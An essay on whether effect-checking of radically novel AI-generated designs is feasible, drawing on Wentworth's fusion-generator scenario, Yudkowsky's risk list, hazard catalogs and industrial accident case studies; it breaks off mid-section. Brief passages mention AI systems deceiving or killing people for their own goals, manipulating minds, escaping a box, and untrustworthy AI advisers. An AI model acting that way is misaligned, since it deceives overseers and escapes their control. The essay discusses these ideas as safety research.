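# Whether novel designs lack the hazard catalogs that make effect-checking feasible

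## The argument that new designs cannot be checked for harmful effects

Before engineers release an artifact (anything designed and made, such as a machine, chemical, chip, or program), they need to know that it does its job and that it does not also hurt people. Some AI safety researchers argue, mostly in fragments, that if an AI system produced a radically new design, people could confirm that it works but not that it is safe. In this scenario, the AI hides nothing, the people who build the design have good intentions, and the harm is accidental.

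### Two kinds of checking

The specification for a household air conditioner, the written statement of what it should do, might require it to cool a bedroom from 32 °C to 22 °C within an hour, draw less than a kilowatt and stay below some noise limit. An engineer can check all this in an afternoon by running the unit in a test room with a thermometer, a power meter and a sound meter. This work, called specification-checking, can be tedious, and the engineer can do it badly, but it is bounded because the requirements are written down, each has a test, and the work ends after the last test.

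None of those instruments would show what the gas inside the unit does to the upper atmosphere. Manufacturers long filled refrigerators and air conditioners with hydrochlorofluorocarbons, which deplete the ozone layer, according to a McGill University page on the environmental cost of cooling. The page cites a United Nations figure that the most widely used of these gases also has about 2,000 times the global warming potential of carbon dioxide. A unit filled with it would have passed every test in the room. A portable model that blows its waste heat out through a single hose would also have passed, because it cools the air around the thermometer while drawing hot outdoor air into the rest of the house.

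Effect-checking means looking for harms like these and for anything else harmful that an artifact may do, whether or not a specification mentions it. This search has no natural end, because what an air conditioner does depends on the wiring behind it, the child in front of it, the number of other units in the city and the number of years they run. The ozone damage comes from millions of machines, so examining one machine would not have revealed it. An engineer can report that the unit meets its specification after three tests, but a report that it has no harmful effects is a claim about every circumstance the unit will ever meet, and no one can check them all.

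Engineers stop looking for harmful effects at some point, and a hazard catalog usually gives them a decent reason for stopping where they do. In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome that the people concerned want to avoid, such as a death, an injury or a polluted river. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to a loss, such as water pooling beside a live wire. A failure mode is a particular way in which a part or a function stops working as intended, such as a drain clogging and letting the water pool. A hazard catalog is a recorded list of hazards or failure modes for a kind of artifact, which engineers use to check new artifacts of that kind. Someone who designs an air conditioner today knows to check for clogged drains and leaking refrigerant because people recorded those problems in earlier air conditioners. The catalog puts a limit on part of an otherwise endless search,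 because the engineer can go down the list.

### The fusion generator

The best-known story of an effect-check failing because nobody asked the right question comes from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want). In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a hypothetical descendant of the language model GPT-3, to design a cheap and simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The user builds it, finds that it works as promised and shares the plans online, and soon much of the world has cheap, clean power. Someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, and asking GPT-N would have revealed this, but the user never asks. By the time people work it out for themselves, everyone has downloaded the plans, which can't be recalled, and anyone with a garage can build a thermonuclear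 weapon.

The specification check in this story succeeds completely. Wentworth compares the AI's user to someone using a table saw. Relying on the operator's good sense is usually fine with a saw, since it is fairly obvious what leads to a bad outcome. But the main reason to want a powerful AI is that it can handle problems too complicated for people, and those are the problems whose dangers are least likely to be obvious. Wentworth writes that someone using an AI for such a problem "won't even know the right questions to ask".

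One reader of the post thought the physics far-fetched and pointed out that a bomb-maker with a design must still obtain materials and hide an enormous electricity bill. This objection weakens the example more than the worry behind it. Another reader described how the omission might happen without ill will. Suppose that 99 in 100 people able to invent an easy fusion reactor would notice the bomb risk and keep quiet, while the other would miss it and publish. A model that has learned to imitate published writing would then imitate the one who missed it.

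A third objection is that the scenario is about misuse. The AI did what its user wanted, and other people later cause the harm by using a dangerous technology. On this reading, the remedy is to control access to the model, perhaps by not releasing its weights. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) makes a related but more general argument that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is that it confers raw power and lowers the barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not an AI escapes control.

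The label is not very important for effect-checking, because a generator that converts easily into a bomb is a hazard whoever converts it, and a good check before publication would have found the danger. Wentworth similarly told a reader who wanted to restrict the model to its designers that restriction is necessary, but that a small, well-meaning group could ask for a generator and forget to ask about bombs just as easily as the public could.

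### Cold air in the thirteenth century

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made a broader claim about what people can foresee. It appears in a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, first published in June 2022 and available on MIRI's website. Most of the list concerns AI systems that would deceive or kill people in pursuit of their own goals, and much of it does not apply to accidental harm, but three entries do.

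Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options that people do not, so they cannot foresee all the consequences of its output by thinking hard about it. The output also takes effect through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly understand. And a plan that people could not have made themselves must rest on something they did not know, if only that these particular steps lead to that result, so their existing knowledge will not be enough to work out everything else the steps lead to. Yudkowsky concludes that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's proposal in advance, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain.

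Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, but this is true of specification-checking and so does not answer the argument about harmful effects. People who could never have cut a key can still try it in a lock. If it turns, they learn that it opens that door, but not which other doors it fits.

The list also contains an air conditioner. Yudkowsky suggests that people in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct drawing of its design would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine exploits laws of physics they had never heard of. He uses the example to argue that a superintelligence could manipulate human minds by means its victims would not understand even after seeing them, and hence that keeping such a system locked in a box will not work. Applying the example to the hazards of artifacts is a further step, though a short one. The medieval observers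 could do the specification-check by standing in front of the vent, but with no notion of ozone, they could not have worried about damage to the ozone layer.

The air conditioner example supports a slightly broader point than the argument needs. The engineers who filled air conditioners with ozone-depleting gases knew exactly how the machines cooled the air, but chemists did not describe the damage until 1974, about forty years after the first refrigerants of that family went on sale. Understanding how an artifact works is evidently not enough to reveal its effects, and this problem can arise even when no superior intelligence is involved.

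### The argument in four premises

No author seems to have stated the whole argument outright. Wentworth and Yudkowsky supply most of the pieces, and assembled, they look like this:

1. Effect-checking of familiar artifacts is feasible because engineers have hazard catalogs for them.
2. Hazard catalogs come from experience with similar artifacts.
3. Radically novel AI designs will not be similar enough to earlier artifacts for the existing catalogs to cover them.
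4. Nothing else can do the catalogs' work in time.

Therefore people cannot check such designs for their effects.

Premise 1 rests on the example of the table saw, whose dangers are obvious to people who have had a long time to learn them. Premise 2 is close to what Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), describes as the normal way of working in most technical fields, where people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Premise 3 draws on Yudkowsky's entries about unforeseen options and on Wentworth's remark that people will want AI for the problems they understand least. One objection to premise 3 is that inventors mostly build from known parts.

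The argument concludes that people would not know whether a novel design is harmful, but the design could still be safe. Checks on familiar products such as toasters can also miss some hazards, so "cannot check" must mean that effect-checking of the new design would fall far below the standard people accept for familiar ones.

Premise 4 matters most, because catalogs are only one tool and the argument fails if another tool would work. Some methods of hazard analysis, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), do not start from a list of past failures. Wentworth does not discuss these methods, but the 2022 post discusses two other substitutes, testing the design and asking an AI what to look for.

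Wentworth argues that testing helps when the problem shows up in the test, but that otherwise nothing in the procedure draws anyone's attention to it. The historical example is leaded gasoline. It made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory trial of the fuel would have shown its harm to people. A test that could reveal the harm had to run for decades on a large population, which is effectively what happened when the fuel came into general use. The example supports the words "in time" in premise 4 quite well. It is weaker support for premise 3, because physicians had known for centuries that lead is a poison, and people used it in gasoline even though it was already a listed hazard.

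Wentworth considers the idea of asking an AI through the example of a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord watches his enemy pile dung on a cloth over a hole, run water through it, and mix what comes out with coal and brimstone. To him, this looks no more threatening than a religious ceremony. An AI adviser could warn him that the powder will explode, but he could not easily confirm this. He lacks the background to follow the explanation, and testing it would mean mixing explosives at home from a recipe he does not understand. If a second AI assured him that the ceremony lets the enemy see distant places, he could not tell which adviser was wrong, even after hearing them debate.

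This is a good argument against trusting an adviser of unknown character, but it is weaker against the accidental version of the problem. Wentworth grants that an AI people already had reason to trust could tell them what to look for, and the fusion scenario stipulates a model that would have answered truthfully. A user who ended every request by asking what harm could result might have prevented the catastrophe. The remaining difficulty is that an honest adviser can also be mistaken, and the lord would be unable to tell.

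Yudkowsky's contribution to premise 4 is the point that people can solve very hard problems given enough attempts, but they do not get a second attempt if the first failure kills everyone. Yudkowsky is talking about building the AI rather than checking what it designs, but the same reasoning applies to an artifact whose first accident would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to add the hazard to the catalog. It does not apply to an artifact whose first accident would burn down one house.

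### Two early replies

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to the fusion scenario soon after it appeared. He first objected that nothing is ever guaranteed to be safe, so saying this about AI tools tells us little about how much risk there is. Wentworth answered that making a system safe from the start is like rolling dice once, while relying on each user's judgment is like rolling them every time someone uses the system, so that sooner or later a roll comes up badly.

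Shah thought this was too strong. In the discussion under *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Shah suggested that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people came to understand how accidents happen and took more care with dangerous technologies. Programmers already use debuggers and other tools to catch what they would miss, and people could do the same with AI. In the dice analogy, Shah hoped that the rate of rolls would shrink exponentially, so that the total number stays finite however long people continue.

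The chance of escaping disaster depends heavily on whether the number of rolls per year falls over time. If each roll carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through ten rolls a year for fifty years without one is 0.99 to the power 500, which is less than 1 percent. If the number of rolls instead starts at ten and halves every year, there are only about twenty rolls in total, and the chance of escape is about 82 percent.

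In reply, Shah mostly accepts the first two premises but sees them as grounds for optimism, because people learn from experience and should be left to keep learning. Wentworth in effect answers this in a 2022 post, though it is not addressed to Shah. People can learn from accidents only if the accidents are visible and come early enough to matter. Experience with a system also doesn't reveal which of its untried settings are dangerous. In the earlier discussion, Wentworth imagined a cockpit with many levers, switches and dials, where a known combination extends the flaps but also retracts the landing gear if one other switch is in the wrong position on a Thursday afternoon. Nobody can try every combination, since even thirty two-way switches allow more than a billion.

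Even so, the historical trend Shah points to is real evidence, and the cockpit example does not negate it, since aircraft have had many switches for a long time. Wentworth's answer is strongest for harms that are slow, hidden or too large to survive, but Shah seems to have the stronger argument for ordinary new machines.

The other reply came in a 2022 comment on a post by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. The commenter pointed out that the fusion story does not depend on the AI, since a human inventor could spend years on a garage generator, succeed, and overlook the bomb in the same way. If so, the problem calls for mundane remedies: compulsory courses that teach inventors to brainstorm unexpected consequences, structured interviews, and red teams that attack a design before anyone else does. The commenter did not expect these remedies, or any AI, to catch everything.

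Wentworth agreed that the story does not depend on the AI and said the important thing is for the ability to notice subtle problems to grow along with the ability to build. A system that designs machines far too complex for people to reason about would have to be matched by equally superhuman reasoning about whether those machines will do what people intend, and a training course for inventors will not supply that.

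This answer is only as strong as premise 3, which the fusion generator example supports poorly. The hydrogen bomb is the best-known fusion device, so a red team reviewing plans for a garage reactor would very likely ask about weapons early on. The user in the story missed a hazard that others had already cataloged, and a training course can fix that kind of mistake.

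## What hazard catalogs contain and how well they cover familiar designs

The argument's first two premises are that hazard catalogs make it feasible to check familiar artifacts for harm, and that these catalogs come from experience with similar artifacts. Both are roughly right about factory machines and chemical plants. But the catalogs miss more hazards than the first premise suggests, and some rely much less on experience with similar artifacts than the second suggests.

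### Four forms of catalog

The broadest lists cover almost any machine with a motor and a moving part. One is in ISO 12100, a 2010 standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is now revising. An annex to the draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), sorts hazards into ten groups, including mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise and radiation hazards, and lists origins and consequences for each group. For mechanical hazards, the origins include falling objects, stored energy and high pressure, and the consequences include crushing, entanglement and injection (fluid forced through the skin). Designers combine terms from the two lists to describe a hazard in their own machine, such as "crushing due to moving elements". Other tables list tasks that expose people to hazards, such as clearing a jam, and events that can hurt them, such as an unexpected start-up.

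In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through a system's parts one by one and fill in a table with the ways each part can fail, what would follow and what would prevent it. FMEA began as a US military procedure in 1949, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2025). MacGregor, in *Results Matter*, describes a related method for oil and gas plants. One entry for a control valve is that it fails open. Another is that it fails open while its bypass is also open, which can create a hazard that the first failure alone does not.

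Design codes mostly leave the hazards implicit and give engineers rules for avoiding them. For example, the European Union's *Directive 2014/29/EU* (2014) on simple pressure vessels guards against flying fragments by requiring metal ductile and tough enough that a vessel does not shatter if it ruptures at its lowest working temperature.

The best-known code of this kind is the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the society's first decade, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*, and users added to the danger by raising the pressure to get more work out of them. In 1905 a boiler explosion leveled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. ASME recounts that it conceived the code in 1911 and published it in 1915 as a single 114-page book. The 2001 edition had more than 16,000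 pages, in a larger format. This history fits premise 2 well, but it also shows that accidents alone do not produce a catalog. Boilers had been exploding for about a century before the code appeared, and most of the explosions drew only local attention.

The nonprofit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of more than 900 kinds of software flaw. Researchers also use it to grade AI-written code. Entry 787, the out-of-bounds write, describes a program that writes data before the beginning or past the end of the memory set aside for it. The entry gives typical consequences, ways to prevent the flaw and examples from real products. Such a flaw is a hazard in the safety engineer's sense only if the program controls something that could hurt someone.

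### A pressure vessel

A steel tank for compressed air shows how useful a hazard list can be. Suppose the tank is a cylinder one meter across and two meters long, with walls 10 millimeters thick, and is meant to hold air at 10 bar, or ten times atmospheric pressure. Without a list, an engineer asking whether the tank could hurt anyone would have no obvious place to stop.

The first step is to fix the conditions of use. For small air tanks, Directive 2014/29/EU requires the manufacturer to define the vessel's intended use and choose its maximum pressure and its minimum and maximum temperatures. A manufacturer who chooses a minimum above −10 °C must still use metal that meets the requirements at −10 °C. This helps protect an owner who keeps a tank meant for indoor use in an unheated shed.

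The tank in the example is large enough to fall under a second law, the European Union's *Directive 2014/68/EU* (2014) on pressure equipment, which lists the loads that designers must consider. Applied to this tank, the list produces questions like these:

| Entry in the list | Question about the tank | How an engineer answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal pressure | Will the wall hold? | Stress is pressure times radius divided by thickness, here 50 megapascals. Ordinary steel starts to yield at roughly 250. |
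| Temperature | Will the steel turn brittle in winter? | Break a sample at the lowest temperature. |
| Mass of contents, in use and under test | Will the legs hold? | The tank holds about 20 kilograms of air, but about 1.6 tonnes of water when inspectors fill it for a pressure test. |
| Traffic, wind and earthquake | Will anything knock it over? | Calculate the sideways forces at the site. |
| Forces from supports and piping | Will a hot pipe pull on the tank as it expands? | Calculate the expansion. |
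| Corrosion, erosion and fatigue | Will it still hold in 20 years? | Losing 0.1 millimeters a year leaves 8 millimeters, and the stress rises to about 63 megapascals. |
| Decomposition of unstable fluids | Can the contents break down? | Air cannot. |

Directive 2014/68/EU also requires designers to consider loads that may occur together, taking into account how likely the combination is. Seven entries make 21 pairs, and an engineer can dismiss most of them quickly. Other headings cover matters such as draining, wear, safety devices and fire outside the vessel. The whole exercise might take a few days, after which the engineer can show which questions they considered and how they answered them.

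The third row of the table is perhaps the best example of why catalogs are useful. Someone designing an air tank will naturally make its legs strong enough to hold it full of air, and might not consider the weight of the water used in the test until the legs buckle.

The last row shows how an engineer could use the list and still miss a hazard. Air is stable, so the engineer might tick the box and move on, but oil from the compressor can collect in the pipes and tank of an air system and explode. The list is also open-ended, since it contains the word "etc." twice. The same directive, in the text that EU Monitor publishes, requires safety margins against "all relevant failure modes", which engineers can provide only if they already know what those modes are, as they mostly do for steel tanks.

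### Lists from accidents and lists from physics

Much of the ASME code could only have come from experience with boilers and similar equipment. For example, early boilers often burst because corrosion had eaten into the edges of their overlapping plates, which nobody could have predicted from the properties of steam alone.

By contrast, many entries in the machinery list annexed to ISO 12100 are physical conditions that are not specific to any type of machine, such as gravity, kinetic energy, stored energy and vacuum, although ISO says the standard's principles rest on knowledge of accidents and incidents. The University of Kentucky's *Common Hazards and Descriptions* (2018), a list for reviewing ordinary jobs, also includes physical conditions of this kind. Its entry on fire lists the heat, fuel and oxygen that a fire needs, and an engineer can look for all three in a device that nobody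 has built before.

Some safety engineers work from checklists of energy sources alone. The idea behind these lists goes back to the 1960s, when the psychologist James Gibson and the physician William Haddon argued that injuries come from energy reaching the body in amounts it cannot withstand. Energy comes in only a few forms, so an analyst can ask where a design stores or releases each one and what stands between it and a person. An analyst using such a list on the garage fusion generator from Wentworth's story would ask about heat, high voltage, radiation and the sudden release of nuclear energy, without needing records of earlier accidents with such generators.

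This is a problem for premise 2 as it stands. General lists also come from experience, as a defender of the premise could reply. The ISO list includes ionizing radiation as an origin of hazards and mutation as a consequence. No one could have written that entry before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, and people learned what the rays do partly by injuring themselves. But the entry is based on experience of radiation and human bodies, so it covers any future machine that emits radiation, however little it resembles an X-ray tube.

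General lists are also less useful because they are vague and limited in scope. "High pressure" alerts an engineer to the danger of a tank bursting, but not to the effects of cold weather on steel. Much of the difference between the ISO annex and the 16,000 pages of the ASME code is detail of this sort. ISO 12100 covers injury and damage to people's health, but not damage to the environment. Even if a designer in 1935 could have applied it perfectly to a refrigerator, they would not have found the damage to the ozone layer. An energy checklist would have missed it too, because the refrigerant releases no harmful energy itself but lets in more ultraviolet light from the sun.

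### What checks of familiar plants miss

Chemical plants are a good test of premise 1 because they are dangerous, many countries legally require hazard studies of them, and their accidents leave records. The usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. According to AIChE, three people at Imperial Chemical Industries worked out the first version in 1963 while studying the design of a phenol plant. In a HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each part of a process. For example, when the team applies "reverse" to the flow in a pipe, it asks what could push the fluid backward and what would happen next. The guide words are general, and STPA is even more general, but the answers come from what the team knows.

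*Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) was an early Finnish attempt to measure how much such methods find. Suokas and Pyy collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven process plants and added 18 from a data bank. They judged which of the contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified if analysts had applied them to the whole plant.

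The methods scored 0.55 overall, with 0.66 on physical factors, 0.49 on human factors and 0.33 on management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators misreading the state of the process were the hardest to catch. These scores may be too high, since Suokas and Pyy already knew what had gone wrong when they judged what an analyst would have noticed. But most accidents have several contributing factors, and an analyst who finds one may be able to prevent the accident.

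*Using Accident Anatomy Analysis and Small Language Models* (Taylor, 2025) reports on risk analyses of 105 process plants over 36 years. Taylor led the HAZOP workshops with plant or design engineers and senior operators, and supplemented them with human error analyses and other checks. The plants later had 82 major accidents, which killed 168 people. The analyses had predicted half of the accidents, but poor safety management let them happen anyway. The other half involved rare types of hazard that the analysts did not know about at the time.

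The analyses may have found more than half of the hazards, because a hazard that analysts found and managers dealt with caused no accident and so is not among the 82. Suppose every hazard left in place was equally likely to cause an accident. If managers failed to deal with one in ten known hazards, the accidents would split evenly only if the analysts had found ten hazards for every one they missed, or about 91 percent. If managers failed to deal with half of the known hazards, the figure would be about 67 percent. But the missed hazards were rare types, each probably less likely than average to cause an accident, so these percentages may be too high.

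Still, 82 major accidents is a sobering record for familiar kinds of plant that experienced people had examined with the standard methods. Even if every plant had run for all 36 years, that would be one major accident for every 46 years of plant operation.

Some of the hazards that teams miss are ordinary. MacGregor took completed HAZOP studies of two oil and gas sites and reanalyzed the same drawings with the rival method that includes the bypass-valve entry. The HAZOP team had listed 58 separate causes of trouble at the first site, against 93 from the rival method, and 67 at the second, against 119. The first HAZOP study did not mention loss of power or loss of the compressed air that works the instruments. MacGregor promotes the rival method, and a longer list of causes is not necessarily better. The HAZOP teams also caught hazards that the drawings did not show, such as forest fire. But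 the comparison suggests that people overlook hazards that are on everyone's list. MacGregor also cites a review of 21 major accidents in the United States between 1998 and 2008, in which failure to identify a credible cause was the most common contributing factor.

Making the lists longer helps only up to a point, because a team may not look up a listed hazard or may not find it credible. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, mentions a standard handbook with a 46-page checklist of questions and argues that no team could use it throughout a study, because boredom and fatigue would soon cancel out the benefit. Baybutt also points out that teams tend to dismiss scenarios that no member has experienced, especially at plants that have run well for years. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and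 scenario definition*, list the quality of human imagination among the main challenges for HAZOP and FMEA.

### Toulouse and Buncefield

That is more or less what happened in two of Europe's worst industrial accidents of the 2000s. In September 2001 a warehouse of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertilizer factory in Toulouse, killing 30 people and causing €1.5 billion in damage. The worst event in the site's safety report for the stored ammonium nitrate was a fire. In December 2005 gasoline overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England, formed a cloud of vapor and exploded. The explosion killed nobody but caused about £1 billion in damage. The worst event in the hazard study was a burning pool of gasoline.

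Both explosions had many precedents. *DyPASI Methodology* (Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) lists ammonium nitrate disasters at Oppau in Germany in 1921, at Texas City and Brest in 1947, and on an Italian cargo ship in the Red Sea in 1954. Vapor clouds had exploded at oil depots about once every five years since the mid-1960s, in places including Houston, Newark, Naples and Jacksonville. After Buncefield, vapor clouds exploded at depots in Puerto Rico and in Jaipur, India, within a week of each other in October 2009.

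Researchers call such events atypical accident scenarios. Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, define them as scenarios that analysts using common methods regularly miss, or leave out without properly assessing the risk, because they depart from normal expectations of what can go wrong or from the usual worst case. They distinguish "unknown knowns", which are on record somewhere without the analysts realizing it, from "unknown unknowns", which have never happened or left no record. They place Toulouse and Buncefield among the unknown knowns. The people who write a safety report may be unaware of such a scenario even when specialists know it well.

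*Towards a new approach for the identification of atypical accident scenarios*, an earlier paper from the same European research project, gives three reasons for the failures: people perceived the risk as low, they did not know about related events, and their methods did not identify the scenario. Only the second reason concerns access to the record, and it is the easiest to fix.

Premise 1 therefore needs some qualification. The relevant experience existed at both sites, and at Buncefield it was recent. But the catalogs that engineers used for these familiar designs were much smaller than those they could have used.

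### DyPASI and carbon capture

The European project's remedy is the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification, or DyPASI. It begins with an ordinary bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event such as a leak in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. The analyst then searches accident databases and the scientific literature for anything relevant to the site, the equipment or the substance, and ranks the results by severity, from near miss to disaster. New scenarios go into the diagram as extra branches. Finally, the analyst adds the barriers that could stop each one, colored to show which worked in past accidents, which failed and which are new suggestions.

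The ranking matters because the most common events are not the worst. For gasoline tanks, Paltrinieri and colleagues found 30 records of fires and other explosions and only 10 of vapor cloud explosions, but they ranked the vapor cloud explosions first because they could be disastrous. A depot that planned for its most frequent accident, as Buncefield did, would be unprepared for the worst one.

Unsurprisingly, a search finds Buncefield-like explosions when the people searching already know about Buncefield. Carbon capture and storage is a more interesting case because there were hardly any accidents to learn from. The technology collects carbon dioxide from power plants or factories and pipes it away to store underground, and when the researchers studied it, there was little operating experience at the planned scale.

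They looked elsewhere for records of carbon dioxide incidents and found 62 involving fire-suppression systems, 39 involving pipelines in the United States, and three natural releases, at a volcano in Indonesia and at Lake Monoun and Lake Nyos in Cameroon. The 1986 release from Lake Nyos suffocated about 1,700 people. Carbon dioxide is heavier than air, so a cloud of it can flow downhill and settle in valleys.

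As a result, Paltrinieri and colleagues added a branch to the diagram for a leaking pipeline. Analysts would normally picture the gas shooting out of the hole in a jet and mixing with air. The new branch covers a slow release, in which the gas slumps to the ground and collects there, and includes the toxic effects, which analysts can easily disregard. A lake supplied this entry in the pipeline's hazard catalog because it had released the same gas, even though a lake is not an artifact, let alone one similar to a pipeline.

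The method cannot find harm from a substance or process that no one has recorded, because the analyst has to know what to search for. To search for carbon dioxide, for example, an analyst has to know that it might escape. Paltrinieri and colleagues describe DyPASI as a way to find unknown knowns. For unknown unknowns, they suggest monitoring an organization's general habits, such as how often it reviews its safety reports. That may make a plant safer overall, but it does not reveal what a new design will do.

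### Familiar and novel designs compared

ISO treats a machine with no standard of its own as a fairly ordinary case. Where a standard exists for a type of machine, experts have already identified its significant hazards, and the designer can apply the measures they specify without estimating each of those risks again. Otherwise, ISO directs the designer to carry out the whole risk assessment, using general tables and standards on single topics such as noise or hot surfaces. The designer of a new kind of machine therefore has more to assess but can still draw on existing material. Among machines that can hurt people only through well-understood forms of energy and known substances, novel designs differ from familiar ones only in degree.

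Unrecorded hazards also differ in kind from recorded ones, because no search can find them. A better search would have found the explosion hazard at Toulouse, but no search in 1935 could have found the ozone damage. Baybutt makes the same point about chemical plants, where people occasionally discover new phenomena and ways of failing that earlier studies could not have included. But this distinction does not separate familiar designs from novel ones. The ozone damage came from familiar household machines, while the most alarming hazard of carbon dioxide pipelines was already on record even though pipelines on the planned scale were new.

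Novel designs will presumably have more unrecorded hazards than familiar ones, and premise 3 is about how many more. The standard they have to meet is lower than the argument implies. People accept chemical plants whose analysts may have missed a tenth or a third of the hazards, so effect-checking for a novel design would have to miss a much larger share before it fell "far below" what is normal.

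Operating experience with a familiar design limits how common the hazards missing from its catalog can be, an advantage that a better catalog would not give a new design. If 3,000 similar tanks each run for a year under similar conditions and none explodes, an engineer can be about 95 percent confident that the chance of an explosion is below one in 1,000 per tank per year, whether or not anyone has listed the cause. The same calculation gives no limit for a tank that has never run. ISO warns designers not to presume that a machine is low-risk because it has no history of accidents, and this applies most strongly to new machines, since they all start with no accidents on record. Even a long record provides little evidence about harms that take decades to appear, such as the damage to the ozone layer.

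## What makes a design novel, and when novelty brings unknown hazards

Premise 3 is that radically novel AI designs will differ too much from earlier artifacts for existing hazard catalogs to cover them. But a machine can differ from its predecessors in several ways, some of which leave most of an old catalog usable.

### Five ways to be new

An aircraft battery could be new in any of these ways:

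| What is new | Example | How an old hazard list can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Range of size or load | A much larger cell of a familiar type | An effect that was too small to matter becomes dangerous |
| Component | A lithium-ion cell in place of a nickel-cadmium one | The new part fails in ways the old one could not |
| Combination | Several cells packed into one case | Trouble in one part sets off trouble in the next |
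| Setting | An industrial battery moved into an airplane | Listed failures happen more often or do more damage |
| Operating principle | A battery drives the propeller, and nothing burns fuel | Some headings no longer apply and others are missing |

Using a familiar design beyond its previous range is probably the easiest kind of novelty to overlook, because nothing on the drawing looks unfamiliar. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was an ordinary suspension bridge, except that it was unusually slender for its length. In November 1940, four months after it opened, a wind of about 65 kilometers an hour twisted it until it fell. Wind had wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but engineers had since built heavier ones and largely stopped worrying about wind.

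New combinations can also bring unknown hazards. In safety rules for Textron business jets (2026), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) points out that connecting lithium cells into packs introduces additional failure modes, so a complete list of failure modes for one cell would be incomplete for the pack.

### Normal and radical design

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, drew a simpler distinction in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In normal design, engineers know from the start how the device works and how its parts are usually arranged, and they can expect a design along those lines to do its job, as designers of propeller planes could in the late 1930s. In radical design, the arrangement or even the working principle is largely unknown, and the designer cannot presume that the device will work. Frank Whittle in Britain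 and Hans von Ohain in Germany were doing radical design around the same time, when they were building the first jet engines.

A new operating principle usually makes a design radical in Vincenti's sense, while a new size, part or setting usually does not. But this distinction is about whether designers can expect a device to work, which is a matter for specification-checking, and doesn't settle whether they know how it could hurt people. The refrigerators that damaged the ozone layer were normal designs with an unknown hazard. The first jet engines were radical, but their obvious dangers were fire, flying metal and loss of power, which engineers knew from older machines.

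So premise 3 requires AI designs to be radical and also to have hazards that nobody has recorded. Even when all of a new design's hazards are known, analysts can misjudge how likely one is or miss one of its causes.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

In January 2013 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later a battery of the same model failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Boston fire, and its report, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), describes what Boeing and the FAA knew beforehand.

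Almost seven years earlier, in March 2006, the FAA had warned that lithium-ion batteries are much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a hot cell sets off reactions that make it hotter still. There was little experience with such batteries in commercial aircraft, so the FAA cited problems that phone and electric car makers had encountered. In its own analysis, Boeing classed smoke and fire from the battery as catastrophic and listed a short circuit inside a cell as one possible cause of venting, the release of gas from a cell.

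Boeing misjudged how often cells would vent and how far a failure would spread. It predicted about one venting in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours by the second venting, a rate of about one in 26,000, or nearly 400 times the prediction. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more ventings that early would have been about 1 in 74,000. The Japan Transport Safety Board later counted three cases of overheating cells in under 250,000 flight hours, which is still at least 120 times the predicted rate.

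The prediction had some support, because GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use and none had failed. Each 787 battery has eight cells, so one venting in 10 million hours of battery use means one in 80 million hours of cell use. If the industrial cells ran around the clock, they would need about two years without a failure to support that rate with 95 percent confidence. The rate may therefore have been sound for industrial cells, but airplanes were a new setting with stresses such as changes in altitude, and the NTSB found no documented comparison of the two settings.

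The belief that a short circuit in one cell would not spread relied heavily on one test. In November 2006, GS Yuasa drove a nail through a cell of a preproduction battery, and the neighboring cells warmed but did not vent. The company ran the test at about the temperature of the electronics bay in flight, far below the battery's approved limit of 70 °C. When investigators later drove a nail into a battery at 70 °C, thermal runaway spread to every cell.

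That limit was itself a mistake. Boeing had set it at the same value as for nickel-cadmium batteries in other airplanes. The value suited those batteries but made the lithium-ion ones less safe, because their cells began to heat themselves at about 62 °C. There had also been a warning in the same month as the nail test, when a 787 development battery caught fire while charging at another company, Securaplane. Investigators suspected that a short circuit inside a cell had started the fire.

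None of this is evidence of an unknown hazard, so the case supports premise 3 less than it might seem to. But it does show that experience with phones is a much better guide to which hazards a battery poses in an airplane than to how likely they are. Boeing's repair partly accounted for this. Besides changing the battery, the company put it in a steel enclosure with a duct that carries smoke out of the airplane, which helps no matter what starts the fire.

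### Castle Bravo

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recounts that the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers believed that only the lithium-6 would contribute to the yield. Instead the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, much faster than they expected.

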